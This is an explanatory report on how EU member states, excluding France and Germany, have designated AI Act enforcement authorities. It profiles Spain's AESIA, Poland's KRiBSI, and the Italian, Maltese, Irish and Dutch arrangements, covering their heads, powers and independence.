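# AI Act supervisory authorities in EU member states other than France and Germany, and their heads

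## What the AI Act requires of member states, and how many have complied

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. The Act bans a short list of practices and puts detailed duties on the makers and users of high-risk AI systems, which include systems in listed uses such as recruitment or credit scoring, and safety parts of regulated products. It also requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot or a deepfake. Because the Act is a regulation, these duties bind companies directly in all 27 member states. But enforcement depends on national law. Each state has to choose the authorities that will investigate and fine, and many missed the deadline.

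### National authorities and the European AI Office

National authorities supervise AI systems, which are finished applications such as a program that ranks job applicants. The European AI Office, a department of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose AI models, the large models that companies build into such applications. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their market access and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

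*Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, calls this a hybrid model and notes researchers' concern that leaving part of the enforcement to national authorities could make it uneven. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, also relies on national authorities, but it requires them to follow a common procedure in cross-border cases. Under the AI Act, member states meet in a European AI Board, which advises and coordinates.

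*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026. It gave the EU's AI Office, instead of national authorities, exclusive charge of two groups of AI systems. The first group is systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model or on one from the same corporate group. The second is systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. ChatGPT now fits both descriptions because the Commission has designated it a very large search engine, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

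Member states still supervise AI in regulated products, critical infrastructure and the courts, as well as systems provided by police forces, border authorities and financial institutions. They also supervise organisations that use AI made by others. For example, a recruitment agency that uses a chatbot to sift applications answers to its national authority, even if the chatbot's maker answers to the AI Office. A national authority that suspects the maker of breaking the rules can send the AI Office a reasoned request, and the Office has four months to say whether it will act.

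It is doubtful for now that the transfer makes enforcement stronger. Uuk cites a *New York Times* finding from September 2026 that only about 40 people worked in the AI Office's safety unit. The Omnibus adds a requirement that the Office receive adequate resources, subject to the EU's ordinary budget procedure.

### Three kinds of authority and their powers

The market surveillance authority, which checks AI systems once they are on the market, is the body that matters most to companies. The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* lists remote monitoring and access to a provider's documentation, data sets and source code among its powers. Under Article 74, an authority can demand source code only for a high-risk system, and only after tests and documents have proved insufficient to determine whether the system complies. The EU's general market surveillance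 law, Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, adds the power to inspect premises without warning and to order a product's withdrawal or recall.

Article 99 of the Act sets the maximum fines:

- €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover for a banned practice;
- €15 million or 3% for most other breaches, including breaches of the transparency rules;
- €7.5 million or 1% for giving an authority false or misleading information.

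The maximum fine is the higher of the two figures for a large company and the lower for a small or medium-sized one. The Omnibus extended the lower maximum to somewhat larger "small mid-cap" companies, except for banned practices. Each state has to write its own penalty rules, and an authority in a state without them cannot impose fines under the AI Act.

A notifying authority works at an earlier stage. Some high-risk systems, mainly certain biometric ones and AI in products such as medical devices, need an outside assessment before sale. The notifying authority approves and monitors the organisations that carry out these assessments, which are called "notified bodies" once approved. The Omnibus made the lack of a notifying authority matter less, because an authority that already approves assessors under EU product law can now also handle their combined application for AI work, unless its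 state names another.

The third kind, the fundamental rights authority, is typically an ombudsman, an equality body or a data protection authority. It cannot impose fines under the AI Act, but Article 77 lets it obtain documents that companies keep under the Act when it needs them for its own mandate, such as investigating discrimination. Under the Omnibus, it now sends its request to the market surveillance authority, which must hand over the material or get it from the company without undue delay. An ombudsman in a state with no market surveillance authority therefore has nowhere to send an Article 77 request, although it keeps any powers it has to question companies under other laws.

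### What Articles 70 and 74 ask for

Article 70 requires every member state to have at least one market surveillance authority and at least one notifying authority, which together are called the national competent authorities. They must act independently and without bias, and have enough money, equipment and staff, including people who understand AI, data protection, cybersecurity and fundamental rights. One market surveillance authority must serve as the state's single point of contact for the public, the Commission and other member states. Governments must also report every two years on whether the authorities' resources are adequate.

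States have wide freedom in how they meet these requirements. The Future of Life Institute, an AI-risk nonprofit that tracks the Act's implementation, contrasts Cyprus, where the Commissioner of Communications holds all the roles, with Finland, which spread the work across existing product and sector regulators.

Article 74 narrows that freedom in some fields. For AI in a regulated product, the default supervisor is the authority that already oversees the product. For high-risk AI that a financial institution uses in its financial services, the default is the financial regulator. A state may choose a different supervisor in either case if it ensures coordination with the regulator it passes over.

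The rule is stricter for police, migration, asylum, border control, justice and elections, where the supervisor must be the data protection authority or another body that meets the same legal conditions of appointment and independence. This is because the state itself is often the user of the AI system in these fields, and an ordinary ministry would be checking its own government's work. The requirement makes it hard to place all supervision under a single AI regulator, and even states that want one usually end up with several authorities.

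Five weeks before the deadline, Director-General Roberto Viola of the European Commission wrote to all member states to ask for each authority's remit and legal powers, and for a justification wherever a state departed from the defaults (*National implementation of the Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2025). He asked states without a finished law to report the remaining steps, the expected date of adoption and any political circumstances that might delay it.

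### The timetable after the Digital Omnibus

| Date | What applies or falls due | Effect of the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| 2 November 2024 | States list their fundamental rights authorities | None |
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on prohibited practices | Two new bans from 2 December 2026, on AI that produces sexual images of people without consent and on AI that produces child sexual abuse material |
| 2 August 2025 | States name competent authorities and a single point of contact, notify penalty rules and report on resources | None |
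| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties; Commission enforcement against providers of general-purpose models | Generators already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks to their output |
| 2 August 2027 | Each state has a working regulatory sandbox, a scheme for testing AI under an authority's guidance | One year later than planned |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems in listed uses | 16 months later than planned |
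| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products | One year later than planned |

The Omnibus did not change the August 2025 deadline for naming authorities, so states that have not named theirs are still late. The European Parliament and Council justified the later dates for the high-risk rules partly by the "delayed establishment of national competent authorities". The other main reason was missing technical standards, so the rules might have been postponed even if governments had been better prepared.

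The delay has eased some of the pressure on member states, because most of the heavy work, checking high-risk systems, now starts at the end of 2027. But the old and new bans and the transparency duties already apply, and member states need authorities to enforce them.

### How many states have complied

The requirement to name fundamental rights authorities was easier to meet, since governments mostly had to list existing bodies. Italy and Hungary missed the deadline, and in May 2025 a Commission spokesperson told Euronews (2025) that the Commission was in contact with both. By June 2026 all 27 states had named their authorities, according to the Future of Life Institute.

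Member states did much worse at naming competent authorities. The study *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* found that most were behind schedule a week before the August 2025 deadline, and that many of these had not announced a choice or had made one that had no legal force.

Two often-quoted counts from 2026 measure different things. In March, Marcelin found single points of contact for eight of the 27 member states on the Commission's public list. On 17 June, the Future of Life Institute counted nine states that had designated both a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority. It put another twelve in a middle group, with a bill, an announcement or only one of the two authorities, and found no designation in the remaining six.

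The Commission's list of eight states and the Institute's count of nine, made three months apart, have only five states in common. The Commission's list has one entry per state, depends on what governments notify, and includes contact points that still await a final national decision. Its eight entries were Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia and Lithuania, plus Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain, which were marked as pending. Of these, Latvia, Luxembourg and Spain did not have a complete set of authorities and are not among the Institute's nine. Denmark, Finland, Hungary and Malta are in the Institute's count because they had designated their authorities by June, but they had no entry on that version of the Commission's list. The Institute's count is the better guide to who can legally act.

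*Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?*, a database from the ADAPT Centre, an Irish research centre, gives a much larger number of 72 regulators. It counts individual bodies and covers Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway as well as the EU. Ireland alone has 15 market surveillance authorities in the Institute's overview.

Germany and Poland have moved out of the partly compliant group since June. Germany's law came into force on 29 July 2026, according to Telecompaper's *Federal Network Agency takes central role in AI Regulation monitoring*, and Poland enacted its own in July. At least eleven of the 27 member states had therefore complied by December 2026, sixteen months after the deadline. Excluding France and Germany, at least ten of 25 had complied, up to nine had partly complied, and up to six had designated no authorities. The number that have complied may be higher, because several other governments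 had bills under way in June.

The Institute counted Denmark among the nine states with full designations because of a 2025 law. But when the transparency rules began to apply in August 2026, the responsible ministry confirmed that Denmark had still not decided who would supervise them, according to B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026). A bill to settle the question had lapsed with the March election.

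### Late states and people with complaints

The Commission can take a member state that misses the deadline to the Court of Justice. It first sends a letter of formal notice, which gives the government two months to reply, and can then issue a reasoned opinion before bringing the case. The Court normally fines a state only if the state does not comply with a first judgment.

The European Commission has warned that it may open proceedings against states without a market surveillance authority, but it is not clear whether it has opened any over the AI Act. Neither Marcelin's briefing nor the Institute's June overview mentions a case. That is weak evidence that none exists, since the Commission announces only its key decisions and records the rest in a public register.

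Enforcement of the EU's deforestation law suggests that governments late in naming their AI authorities face little risk of EU action in the short run. EUbusiness' *November 2026 EU infringements package* (2026) records formal notices to Bulgaria, Greece, Malta and Poland for not naming some or all of the authorities that law requires. The deadline was 30 December 2023, and the first formal step came almost three years later. At the same pace, notices about AI authorities would go out in the summer of 2028.

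The gap affects individuals most when they want to complain. Article 85 lets anyone who suspects a breach complain to the market surveillance authority, which must take the complaint into account but does not have to provide compensation or a particular result. If the state has not named an authority, there is nowhere to send the complaint. Johan Busse, chair of Denmark's Data Ethics Council, told B.T. that a citizen who finds an unlabelled deepfake has no real way to complain, even though the labelling rule is in force.

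The AI Office has opened a complaint tool, but only for suspected breaches within its exclusive remit, according to 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The tool may help someone with a complaint against the maker of a big chatbot, but not a job applicant rejected by a local employer's software, because national authorities supervise the employer.

Civil society groups go further, arguing in a text published by the Austrian digital rights organisation epicenter.works that it is impossible to prevent and address AI-related harms effectively under the Act without empowered authorities and national laws. That seems right about enforcement of the Act itself. The job applicant may still have a case under discrimination or data protection law, though it will often be harder to prove without an AI regulator to examine the software.

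Andreas Holbak Espersen of the Confederation of Danish Industry complained to B.T. that companies cannot put off compliance until the next parliamentary year, as the government did with its bill, and that they need an authority to tell them how to follow the rules.

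## Spain and Poland: new bodies created for AI

Spain and Poland each set up a new regulator for AI instead of giving the work to an existing one. Spain opened its agency before the AI Act was final but has not yet passed the law that would set the fines it can impose. In July 2026, Poland adopted a single act covering its regulator, the regulator's procedures and the fines it can impose.

### AESIA, Spain's agency in A Coruña

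Spain's regulator is the Agencia Española de Supervisión de Inteligencia Artificial (AESIA). The government approved its statute on 22 August 2023 in *Real Decreto 729/2023, de 22 de agosto* (BOE, Spain's official gazette, 2023), using an authorisation in a 2022 law on start-up companies. The EU institutions were still negotiating the AI Act, which as proposed would have required every state to choose a "national supervisory authority", and Spain wanted to have one ready. Until the EU rules arrived, AESIA was to supervise on a voluntary basis, partly through quality seals for responsible AI.

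The agency sits in A Coruña, in the north-western region of Galicia, because Spain now chooses the seats of new state bodies through a competition meant to spread them around the country. The cabinet picked A Coruña on 5 December 2022. The city had offered a building called La Terraza, and suitable premises were one of the scoring criteria.

AESIA has its own legal personality and assets, but it belongs to the digital ministry. The ministry's secretary of state for digitalisation and AI is automatically the agency's president. The president chairs the governing council, has the deciding vote in a tie and proposes candidates for director, whom the council then appoints. The medicines agency remains in charge of medical products, and the labour inspectorate remains in charge of employment law.

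### Belda, Gago and the agency's work so far

The first director, Ignasi Belda, a computer scientist and entrepreneur, was chosen ahead of 106 applicants in June 2024. The decree required the council to appoint a director at its first session, due by early December 2023, so the appointment was about six months late. Belda left at his own request on 6 January 2026, according to BOE's *Resolución de 24 de diciembre de 2025* (2026). Alberto Gago Fernández succeeded him the next day, under a second BOE resolution of 24 December 2025 (2026). The council had unanimously approved both the departure and the appointment on 18 December 2025, on the proposal of its president, María González Veracruz.

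Gago has spent his career in public administration, much of it on the rules that AESIA must now apply. According to the ministry's announcement, *Alberto Gago, new director of the Spanish Agency for Artificial Intelligence Supervision* (digital.gob.es, 2025), he worked at the European Commission for eight years, first on health policy and then on EU data laws. He then advised Spain's secretary of state for four years, during which he helped to set up AESIA and took part in the AI Act negotiations during Spain's presidency of the EU Council. Most recently he ran the ministry's office for digital strategy and international affairs.

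The ministry wants him to turn AESIA into a tool that supports citizens and an international reference for AI supervision. The announcement does not mention inspections or fines.

In December 2025 the ministry expected AESIA to reach 55 employees within the next quarter. Under Belda, the agency took part in about 20 EU working groups and opened a channel for questions from the public, which received more than 500. It also helped with Spain's first regulatory sandbox, which the secretary of state's department led. The decree had promised practical guides to the EU requirements, and AESIA published 16 in December 2025. The ministry's budget covers the agency's costs until parliament approves a separate budget for it.

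### Whether AESIA can already impose fines

Press reports have said that AESIA could impose fines from August 2025. The AI Act's chapter on penalties did begin to apply on 2 August 2025, and the 2023 decree lists sanctions among AESIA's tasks. But the decree provides for sanctions only "in accordance with" European rules, which leave the penalty rules to national law.

Spain has not filled that gap. The decree lists no breaches and sets no scale of fines. Even if it did, that would probably not be enough, because under Law 40/2015, the general public-sector law that governs AESIA, only a law passed by parliament can define an administrative offence or give an authority the power to punish it. A company that AESIA fined today would have a strong case for challenging the fine in court.

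The missing piece is a draft law on the good use and governance of AI, which the cabinet approved in its first version on 11 March 2025. It would define the breaches and divide supervision among several authorities:

- the data protection agency for biometric systems and border management;
- the General Council of the Judiciary for AI in the courts;
- the Central Electoral Board for AI in elections;
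- the Bank of Spain, the securities regulator and the insurance directorate for their own parts of finance;
- AESIA for most of the rest.

The first three entries follow from the AI Act's stricter independence rule for police, borders, justice and elections. AESIA would have trouble meeting that rule because a secretary of state presides over it.

Despite the draft, Spain still lacked a complete set of authorities when the Future of Life Institute made its count in June 2026. In the meantime, AESIA can advise companies, answer questions and prepare cases. The data protection agency can still fine a company whose AI system also breaks data protection law. Spanish law generally rules out penalties for conduct that was not a defined offence at the time, so some breaches from this period may never lead to a fine under the AI Act.

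### KRiBSI, Poland's commission

Because AESIA started early, it now advises officials from countries that started later, including Lithuania and Poland in September 2026. At the time, Poland was choosing the first head of its own regulator.

Poland's law on AI systems, *Ustawa z dnia 3 lipca 2026 r. o systemach sztucznej inteligencji* (Dziennik Ustaw, 2026), created the Commission for the Development and Safety of Artificial Intelligence (Komisja Rozwoju i Bezpieczeństwa Sztucznej Inteligencji, or KRiBSI) and made it the country's market surveillance authority and single point of contact. The digital ministry drafted the law, and President Karol Nawrocki signed it in July 2026, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Skargi na AI i piaskownice dla firm* (2026). The law does not cover national defence or the intelligence services. The prime minister, or a minister who coordinates the intelligence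 services, checks their use of AI.

KRiBSI has seven seats. The chair and two deputies hold full-time posts. The competition authority, the financial regulator, the broadcasting council and the telecoms regulator each name one unpaid member. The data protection authority has no seat, but it can send a non-voting representative if it is on Poland's list of fundamental rights authorities.

KRiBSI's chair has one of its seven votes, but also breaks ties and appoints the two deputies. A decision needs a simple majority, with at least five members taking part. If the chair and both deputies vote together, they win any vote with five or six members present, and need a fourth vote only when all seven attend. Until the deputies take office, KRiBSI has five members and cannot decide anything unless all of them take part.

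Anyone who suspects a breach can complain to KRiBSI, which keeps a register of complaints. It can carry out inspections, issue binding decisions and impose fines for breaches of the AI Act or the Polish law. The commission may authorise ministry staff to do much of the practical work in its name, but it must decide on breaches itself. By 31 March each year the chair reports to the Sejm, the lower house of parliament, on inspections, decisions, lost court cases and the leadership's pay.

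KRiBSI has no office staff of its own. A unit of the digital ministry does its administrative work, and the commission's money comes from the section of the state budget for digital affairs. If the commission lacks the staff or equipment that the AI Act requires, the digital minister must correct the shortfall.

### How a company gets a binding opinion

The Polish law lets companies ask KRiBSI in advance how the rules apply to them. The AI Act bans systems that infer emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. A firm developing a camera that warns lorry drivers when their eyes begin to close, for example, could ask whether the ban covers its product.

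On 1 March 2027 it pays 150 zloty, about €35, and files a full description of the camera, limited to this one question. It must add its own legal view, for example that tiredness is a physical state, not an emotion. It also has to declare that no authority or court is already handling a case against it on the same facts, and a false declaration would make the opinion worthless.

KRiBSI then has until 31 March to reply, or until 30 April if it treats the case as especially complicated and tells the firm so. The reply, called an individual opinion, binds the commission and any other public body it consulted. If the commission misses the deadline, the firm's own view counts as the commission's opinion, and the firm gets its 150 zloty back.

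KRiBSI can change or withdraw an opinion that turns out to be wrong, but the firm must not suffer for having followed it until then. KRiBSI cannot change an opinion if the consequences are irreversible.

This gives a small company cheap protection against a very large fine. It also shifts risk to the public, because an understaffed commission could be bound by legal arguments that nobody there has examined. The same firm can file a new question every 30 days. However, KRiBSI must publish its opinions, without names or trade secrets, so other companies can learn from them and critics can challenge them.

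### How Pamela Krzypkowska became chair

The Sejm appoints the chair for five years with the consent of the Senate, the upper house, and nobody may serve more than two terms. Candidates need a master's degree, a substantial record in AI and at least three years of management experience at organisations working in computing.

Poland's AI law was in force by 11 August 2026, and the Sejm had two months to choose the head of the AI commission, according to Interia Biznes' *AI pod nadzorem państwa* (2026). On 4 September, the Sejm allowed its speaker or any 35 deputies to nominate candidates, according to Łozińska's *Kto pokieruje komisją ds. sztucznej inteligencji?* (2026).

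Six days later, 22 civil society organisations asked the speakers of both houses to publish the list of candidates and hold a public hearing. Their appeal, Sieć Obywatelska Watchdog's *Apel o jawny wybór przewodniczącego KRiBSI* (2026), argued that the first chair would greatly influence how Poland applies the new rules, and that an open process would make an independent and qualified choice more likely.

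The organisations got their hearing, and the public could question the candidate, but there was only one, so neither the organisations nor parliament could compare her with anyone else. The candidate, Pamela Krzypkowska, was then deputy director of the digital ministry's GovTech department, according to Łozińska's *Kto pokieruje polskim nadzorem nad sztuczną inteligencją?* (2026). Two days after the hearing, Wirtualnemedia.pl's *To jedyna kandydatka na szefową komisji ds. AI. Pracowała m.in. w Microsofcie* (2026) still described her as the only person formally nominated.

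Krzypkowska studied mathematics and computing at Warsaw University of Technology and philosophy at the University of Warsaw, and once worked for Microsoft. At the ministry she had run the research and innovation department, where she was responsible for PLLuM, the Polish state's language model, and for two publicly backed AI computing centres in Poznań and Kraków.

The Sejm appointed Krzypkowska on 18 September by 271 votes to 24, with 140 abstentions, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Sejm* (2026). Under the law, the Senate consents automatically if it takes no decision within a month. It evidently acted sooner, because by 30 September she was giving interviews as chair.

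### First priorities and first months

According to Rzeczpospolita's *Pierwsze kontrole sztucznej inteligencji już w planie* (2026), Krzypkowska presented KRiBSI at the hearing more as a regulator that gives companies legal certainty and helps them introduce AI safely than as one that punishes them. She called regulatory sandboxes a priority and wanted them to offer technical help as well as legal advice, particularly to small firms. In her view, uncertainty about how an authority will apply a rule can trouble a business more than the rule itself.

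She wanted the first round of inspections to cover banned systems that assess employees' emotions. She also named "undressing" apps and tools that generate child sexual abuse material, the targets of the two new bans of December 2026, and later added the labelling of deepfakes. These are sensible places to start because all the rules involved already apply.

She has also said she wants KRiBSI to respond quickly when alarming stories about AI spread online, and to explain which parts are true. In Rzeczpospolita's *Szefowa Komisji ds. AI* (2026), she rejected talk of AI agents taking control as anthropomorphism. She argued that people design and train these systems and should answer for them. She added that fear is profitable, and that it is worth considering who is issuing a warning and in what context. Her emphasis on human responsibility fits the AI Act, which places its duties on companies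 and other users. Her views may also make her slower to take developers' warnings about their own models at face value.

By 2 November 2026, the Komisja Rozwoju i Bezpieczeństwa Sztucznej Inteligencji (KRiBSI) had held its first meeting, announced the launch of its online services and begun recruiting members for the Social Council for AI, an advisory body that the new law provides for. Its website had sections for complaints and individual opinions. According to the headline of the September interview, complaints had already started by then. The home page had no news of a completed inspection or a fine.

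KRiBSI had not announced any deputies there either, and appointing them may take a while. The law requires an open competition with at least 21 days for applications. A panel of five then proposes up to three candidates to the chair, and one of the five must come from the Social Council, which did not yet have its members.

In early December, Krzypkowska was still giving priority to explaining the AI rules. She told a Warsaw conference that most Polish companies do not understand them and that, in a sense, this is not the companies' fault. She said KRiBSI's job is to guide them as simply as possible, according to Nauka w Polsce's *Szefowa Komisji Rozwoju i Bezpieczeństwa AI* (2026).

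### Independence from the ministries

The AI Act requires national authorities to act independently, and both countries have tied theirs to a ministry that also promotes AI. In Spain, the secretary of state responsible for the government's AI policy also presides over AESIA, can issue directives for its work and proposes its director. The council can also dismiss the director. Gago came to the job from the same secretary of state's department.

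AESIA's statute guarantees its staff technical independence and gives the agency "full autonomy" in carrying out its duties. That may be enough for advice and training, but it would be a weaker protection if AESIA had to investigate a system that the ministry had paid for or promoted.

Poland protects the head of its regulator better. Parliament appoints the chair and can remove her only on listed grounds, such as a criminal conviction, a long illness or a conflict of interest. She may not belong to a political party, own shares in companies that KRiBSI supervises or take most other jobs. Ministry employees who work for the commission are still employed by the ministry but are legally independent during that work. If the chair's post falls vacant, the digital minister decides which deputy fills in.

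Civil society groups raised the issue of independence at the hearing, partly because of Krzypkowska's career. She moved to KRiBSI from the ministry that wrote its founding law and now runs its office. Her experience also counts in her favour, since the law requires experience in AI and few Poles have managed public AI projects as large as hers. Difficulties will arise in particular cases. If a public office uses an assistant built on PLLuM, for example, KRiBSI may have to inspect the use of a model whose development its chair once oversaw. At the hearing she called PLLuM a national asset that Poland must look after.

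The Polish ombudsman objected in June 2026 to having a role in selecting KRiBSI's deputies. An ombudsman who helps choose a regulator's leaders may later have to examine complaints about them, which is a good argument for staying out. The final law gives the ombudsman no seat on the five-member selection panel. The chair names two members, and the Social Council, the data protection authority and the Polish Academy of Sciences name one each.

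KRiBSI may be most open to legal challenge over its supervision of AI used by the police and border guards. The article that makes it the market surveillance authority contains no exception for these fields, where the stricter independence rule applies. Under the EU data protection law behind that rule, a supervisor should choose and direct its own staff, but KRiBSI depends on a ministry for its employees. A police force or software supplier that wanted to resist an inspection could raise this in court.

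## Italy, Malta, Ireland and the Netherlands: existing bodies given the task

Italy, Malta and Ireland gave most of the work of supervising AI to existing bodies, while Spain and Poland founded new regulators. Italy chose two government agencies, and Malta chose an authority that used to certify blockchain software. Ireland divided the work among fifteen bodies and then added a small office to coordinate them. The Netherlands plans to use ten existing bodies, but its law was still a draft in June 2026.

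### Italy: two agencies close to the prime minister

Italy's Law 132/2025, which took effect on 10 October 2025, made the National Cybersecurity Agency (ACN) the market surveillance authority and single point of contact, and the Agency for Digital Italy (AgID) the notifying authority. Denmark's law implementing the AI Act was in force two months earlier, according to the Future of Life Institute, although the Institute calls Italy the first member state to pass one. The Bank of Italy and the securities and insurance regulators supervise AI that financial institutions use in financial services.

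Neither agency has the independence of a data protection authority. ACN, founded in 2021 to protect Italian networks, answers to the prime minister, who appoints its director general. The prime minister also oversees AgID, which has helped public offices go digital since 2012. AgID therefore promotes technology in the public sector while also approving the organisations that will test some of it.

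Bruno Frattasi, a former prefect of Rome, became head of ACN in March 2023. Mario Nobile came to AgID the same year from the infrastructure ministry, where he had run digital systems. Either may have left by December 2026.

The Italian data protection authority, the Garante, wanted the role and told parliament and the government in March 2024 that it had the expertise and independence the AI Act requires. The Commission also raised independence when it reviewed the Italian bill that November, citing the Act's stricter independence rule for supervising AI in policing, borders, justice and elections.

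The government kept both agencies, and under the law the Garante keeps its existing powers. The Garante used those powers in 2023 to have ChatGPT blocked in Italy for about a month, but they cover personal data, not the duties set by the AI Act. If ACN inspects a facial recognition system used by the police, the supplier can raise the Commission's objection in court.

Fines are a more immediate problem. Law 132/2025 left the detailed penalty rules to government decrees due within twelve months, and it is unclear whether these were in force by December 2026. Without them, ACN would be in much the same position as Spain's AESIA.

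### Malta: a certifier becomes a supervisor

Malta's parliament created the Malta Digital Innovation Authority (MDIA) in 2018, when the government was trying to attract blockchain companies. The MDIA offered them voluntary certificates. A developer hired an MDIA-registered auditor to check that the software worked as documented, and the MDIA then decided whether to certify it.

In 2019 Malta extended the scheme to AI and advertised it as the world's first national AI certification programme. It is unclear how many AI systems, if any, went through it. No law required a certificate, so a company had reason to apply only if it believed customers would pay more for a certified product.

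The Malta Digital Innovation Authority (MDIA) is now Malta's lead market surveillance authority, its single point of contact and a notifying authority, according to the Future of Life Institute. The Information and Data Protection Commissioner is a second market surveillance authority. Kenneth Brincat was the MDIA's chief executive in 2025, but he may no longer hold the post.

The MDIA's years of registering and relying on outside auditors are useful preparation for approving assessors. They are less useful for market surveillance, because a certifier deals with companies that apply to it and want to pass, while a market surveillance authority has to find companies that would rather avoid scrutiny.

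### Ireland's fifteen authorities

Ireland met the August 2025 deadline by a week, at least in part. On 25 July 2025 enterprise minister Peter Burke signed Statutory Instrument 366, the Irish Statute Book's *European Union (Artificial Intelligence) (Designation) Regulations 2025* (2025). It divided market surveillance in three:

- the Central Bank of Ireland for high-risk AI in financial services;
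- the Data Protection Commission for police, migration, border control, justice and elections;
- existing product regulators for AI in the products they already oversee.

The minister became the single point of contact. He is also one of four notifying authorities. The other three are the transport minister, the medicines regulator and the communications regulator.

The Irish government presented its full list of fifteen authorities on 16 September, when they joined a national committee on implementing the Act (Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment, 2025). They include the competition authority, the health service, the Marine Survey Office and the Workplace Relations Commission (Irish Legal News, *Ireland designates AI Act enforcement bodies*).

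The July instrument did not cover all of them. It dealt only with products, finance and the policing group, so it named no authority for recruitment, for example. The government agreed on five authorities later and had to designate them through an amendment, according to Mondaq's *Irish Government Publishes General Scheme of AI Bill*. That process was still under way when the outline of the bill appeared in February 2026. The amendment, the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's *European Union (Artificial Intelligence) (Designation) (Amendment) Regulations 2026* (2026), followed that summer. Some of the fifteen authorities had therefore been publicly identified months before they were legally designated.

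Their powers come from the Irish parliament's *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Act 2026*, which President Catherine Connolly signed on 21 July 2026. Inspectors can enter business premises, demand passwords and acquire samples of AI products under a false identity, but they need the occupier's consent or a court warrant to enter a home. An authority can also prohibit a product, seize an unsafe one or order a company to fix a breach.

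Fines take longer to impose. Under the general procedure, an inspector investigates, and the authority refers the case to an independent adjudicator and then adopts the adjudicator's finding. Any fine takes effect only when the High Court confirms it, as William Fry's *Irish AI Office Loses Market Surveillance Role* (2026) explains. The Central Bank and the competition authority have their own procedures. The maximum fine for a public body is €1 million.

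These steps should make Irish fines hard to overturn, but will also make them slow and expensive to impose. An earlier outline of the bill included a levy to fund the system. The government dropped the levy, and William Fry, a Dublin law firm, expected the authorities' resources to become an issue.

The Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Act 2026 (Commencement) Order 2026* (2026) brought the Act into operation on 31 July 2026, except for two paragraphs of the definition that determines which authorities can use the general fining procedure.

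### The AI Office of Ireland

The AI Office of Ireland opened on time on 31 July 2026, the date set by the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Act 2026 (Establishment Day) Order 2026* (2026). The 2026 Act created the office under its Irish name, Oifig IS na hÉireann, and it has replaced the minister as single point of contact.

Paul Byrne is the first chief executive of the AI Office of Ireland. The Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment announced his appointment on 30 July in *AI Office of Ireland established under the AI Regulation Bill 2026* (2026). He was previously executive director for education, innovation and AI at the Medical Council, which regulates Irish doctors. Before that he worked for the regulators of health professionals and of utilities. He is also president of an international alliance of professional regulators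 and wrote its principles for using AI in regulation. His background is mostly in supervising people and professions, so he will depend on others for engineering knowledge.

A seven-member board oversees the Office. Its chair is Mary Doyle, a former senior civil servant in the prime minister's, health and education departments, according to the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's *Minister Burke approves appointment of members to Oifig IS na hÉireann Board* (2026). The members include the law professor Deirdre Ahern and the computer scientist Alan Smeaton, both formerly on the government's AI advisory council. Another member, Michelle Kearney, works in the enterprise department and led the work to set up the Office.

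The Office coordinates the other authorities, gives them access to technical experts and can run regulatory sandboxes. It must also keep a register of banned practices and serious incidents in Ireland. The sectoral authorities, not the Office, have the power to inspect companies and start cases that lead to fines. The Institute of Directors Ireland's *AI Round-Up* (2026) therefore overstates the Office's role by calling the Office the effective "AI regulator" of Ireland.

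The February outline would have made the Office a market surveillance authority in name, though without a sector of its own. The bill published on 17 June left this out. William Fry pointed out that this would put Ireland in breach of Article 70 of the AI Act, which requires the single point of contact to be a market surveillance authority. Parliament passed the bill without amendment. Matheson's *Irish Artificial Intelligence Act 2026 signed into law* (2026) then reported that the government intended to solve the problem with a later instrument. The summer amendment designated "further bodies", but it is uncertain whether the Office is one of them.

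The breach, if it still exists, is technical, since a company or a foreign regulator can contact the Office either way. It shows how fast Ireland legislated, with its presidency of the EU Council starting that July and the EU deadline weeks away.

The haste caused at least one other problem. The Irish Act requires an ombudsman who requests a company's AI documents to inform the market surveillance authority, but the Digital Omnibus replaced that procedure six days after the president signed the Act. Ministers promised a second law for autumn 2026 to take account of the Omnibus.

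The Act declares the Office independent but gives ministers some control over it. The enterprise minister can direct it in writing to follow government policy on AI, and must show each direction to parliament. He cannot issue directions about fines, or about the Office's work in coordinating the other authorities and finding them experts. His ministry funds the Office, and hiring needs his approval and the public expenditure minister's consent. The Act also let him pick the first chief executive, but the board will choose later ones through public recruitment, with his consent. This ministerial control matters less than it would for ACN, because the Office does not decide cases against companies.

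### The Netherlands: two coordinators and a draft law

The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), was monitoring the risks of algorithms well before the AI Act. The tax administration had wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud, partly based on a computer model that scored applicants for risk. After the scandal, the government gave the AP a directorate for algorithms, which started in January 2023. Its planned budget was €1 million in the first year, rising to €3.6 million by 2026. The directorate tracks risks across all sectors and brings Dutch regulators together.

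Aleid Wolfsen, a former judge, Labour MP and mayor of Utrecht, became chair of the AP in August 2016. His second six-year term would run until 2028.

The other coordinator is the digital infrastructure inspectorate, the RDI, which supervises telecoms networks and radio equipment. It was called the Radiocommunications Agency until 2023. Unlike the AP, it is part of the ministry of economic affairs. Angeline van Dijk led it when its name changed, and may have been replaced since.

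In November 2024 the AP and the RDI jointly advised the government on how to divide supervision. They recommended that product regulators keep supervising their products, that the AP supervise most of the listed high-risk uses, and that the AP and the RDI coordinate the rest.

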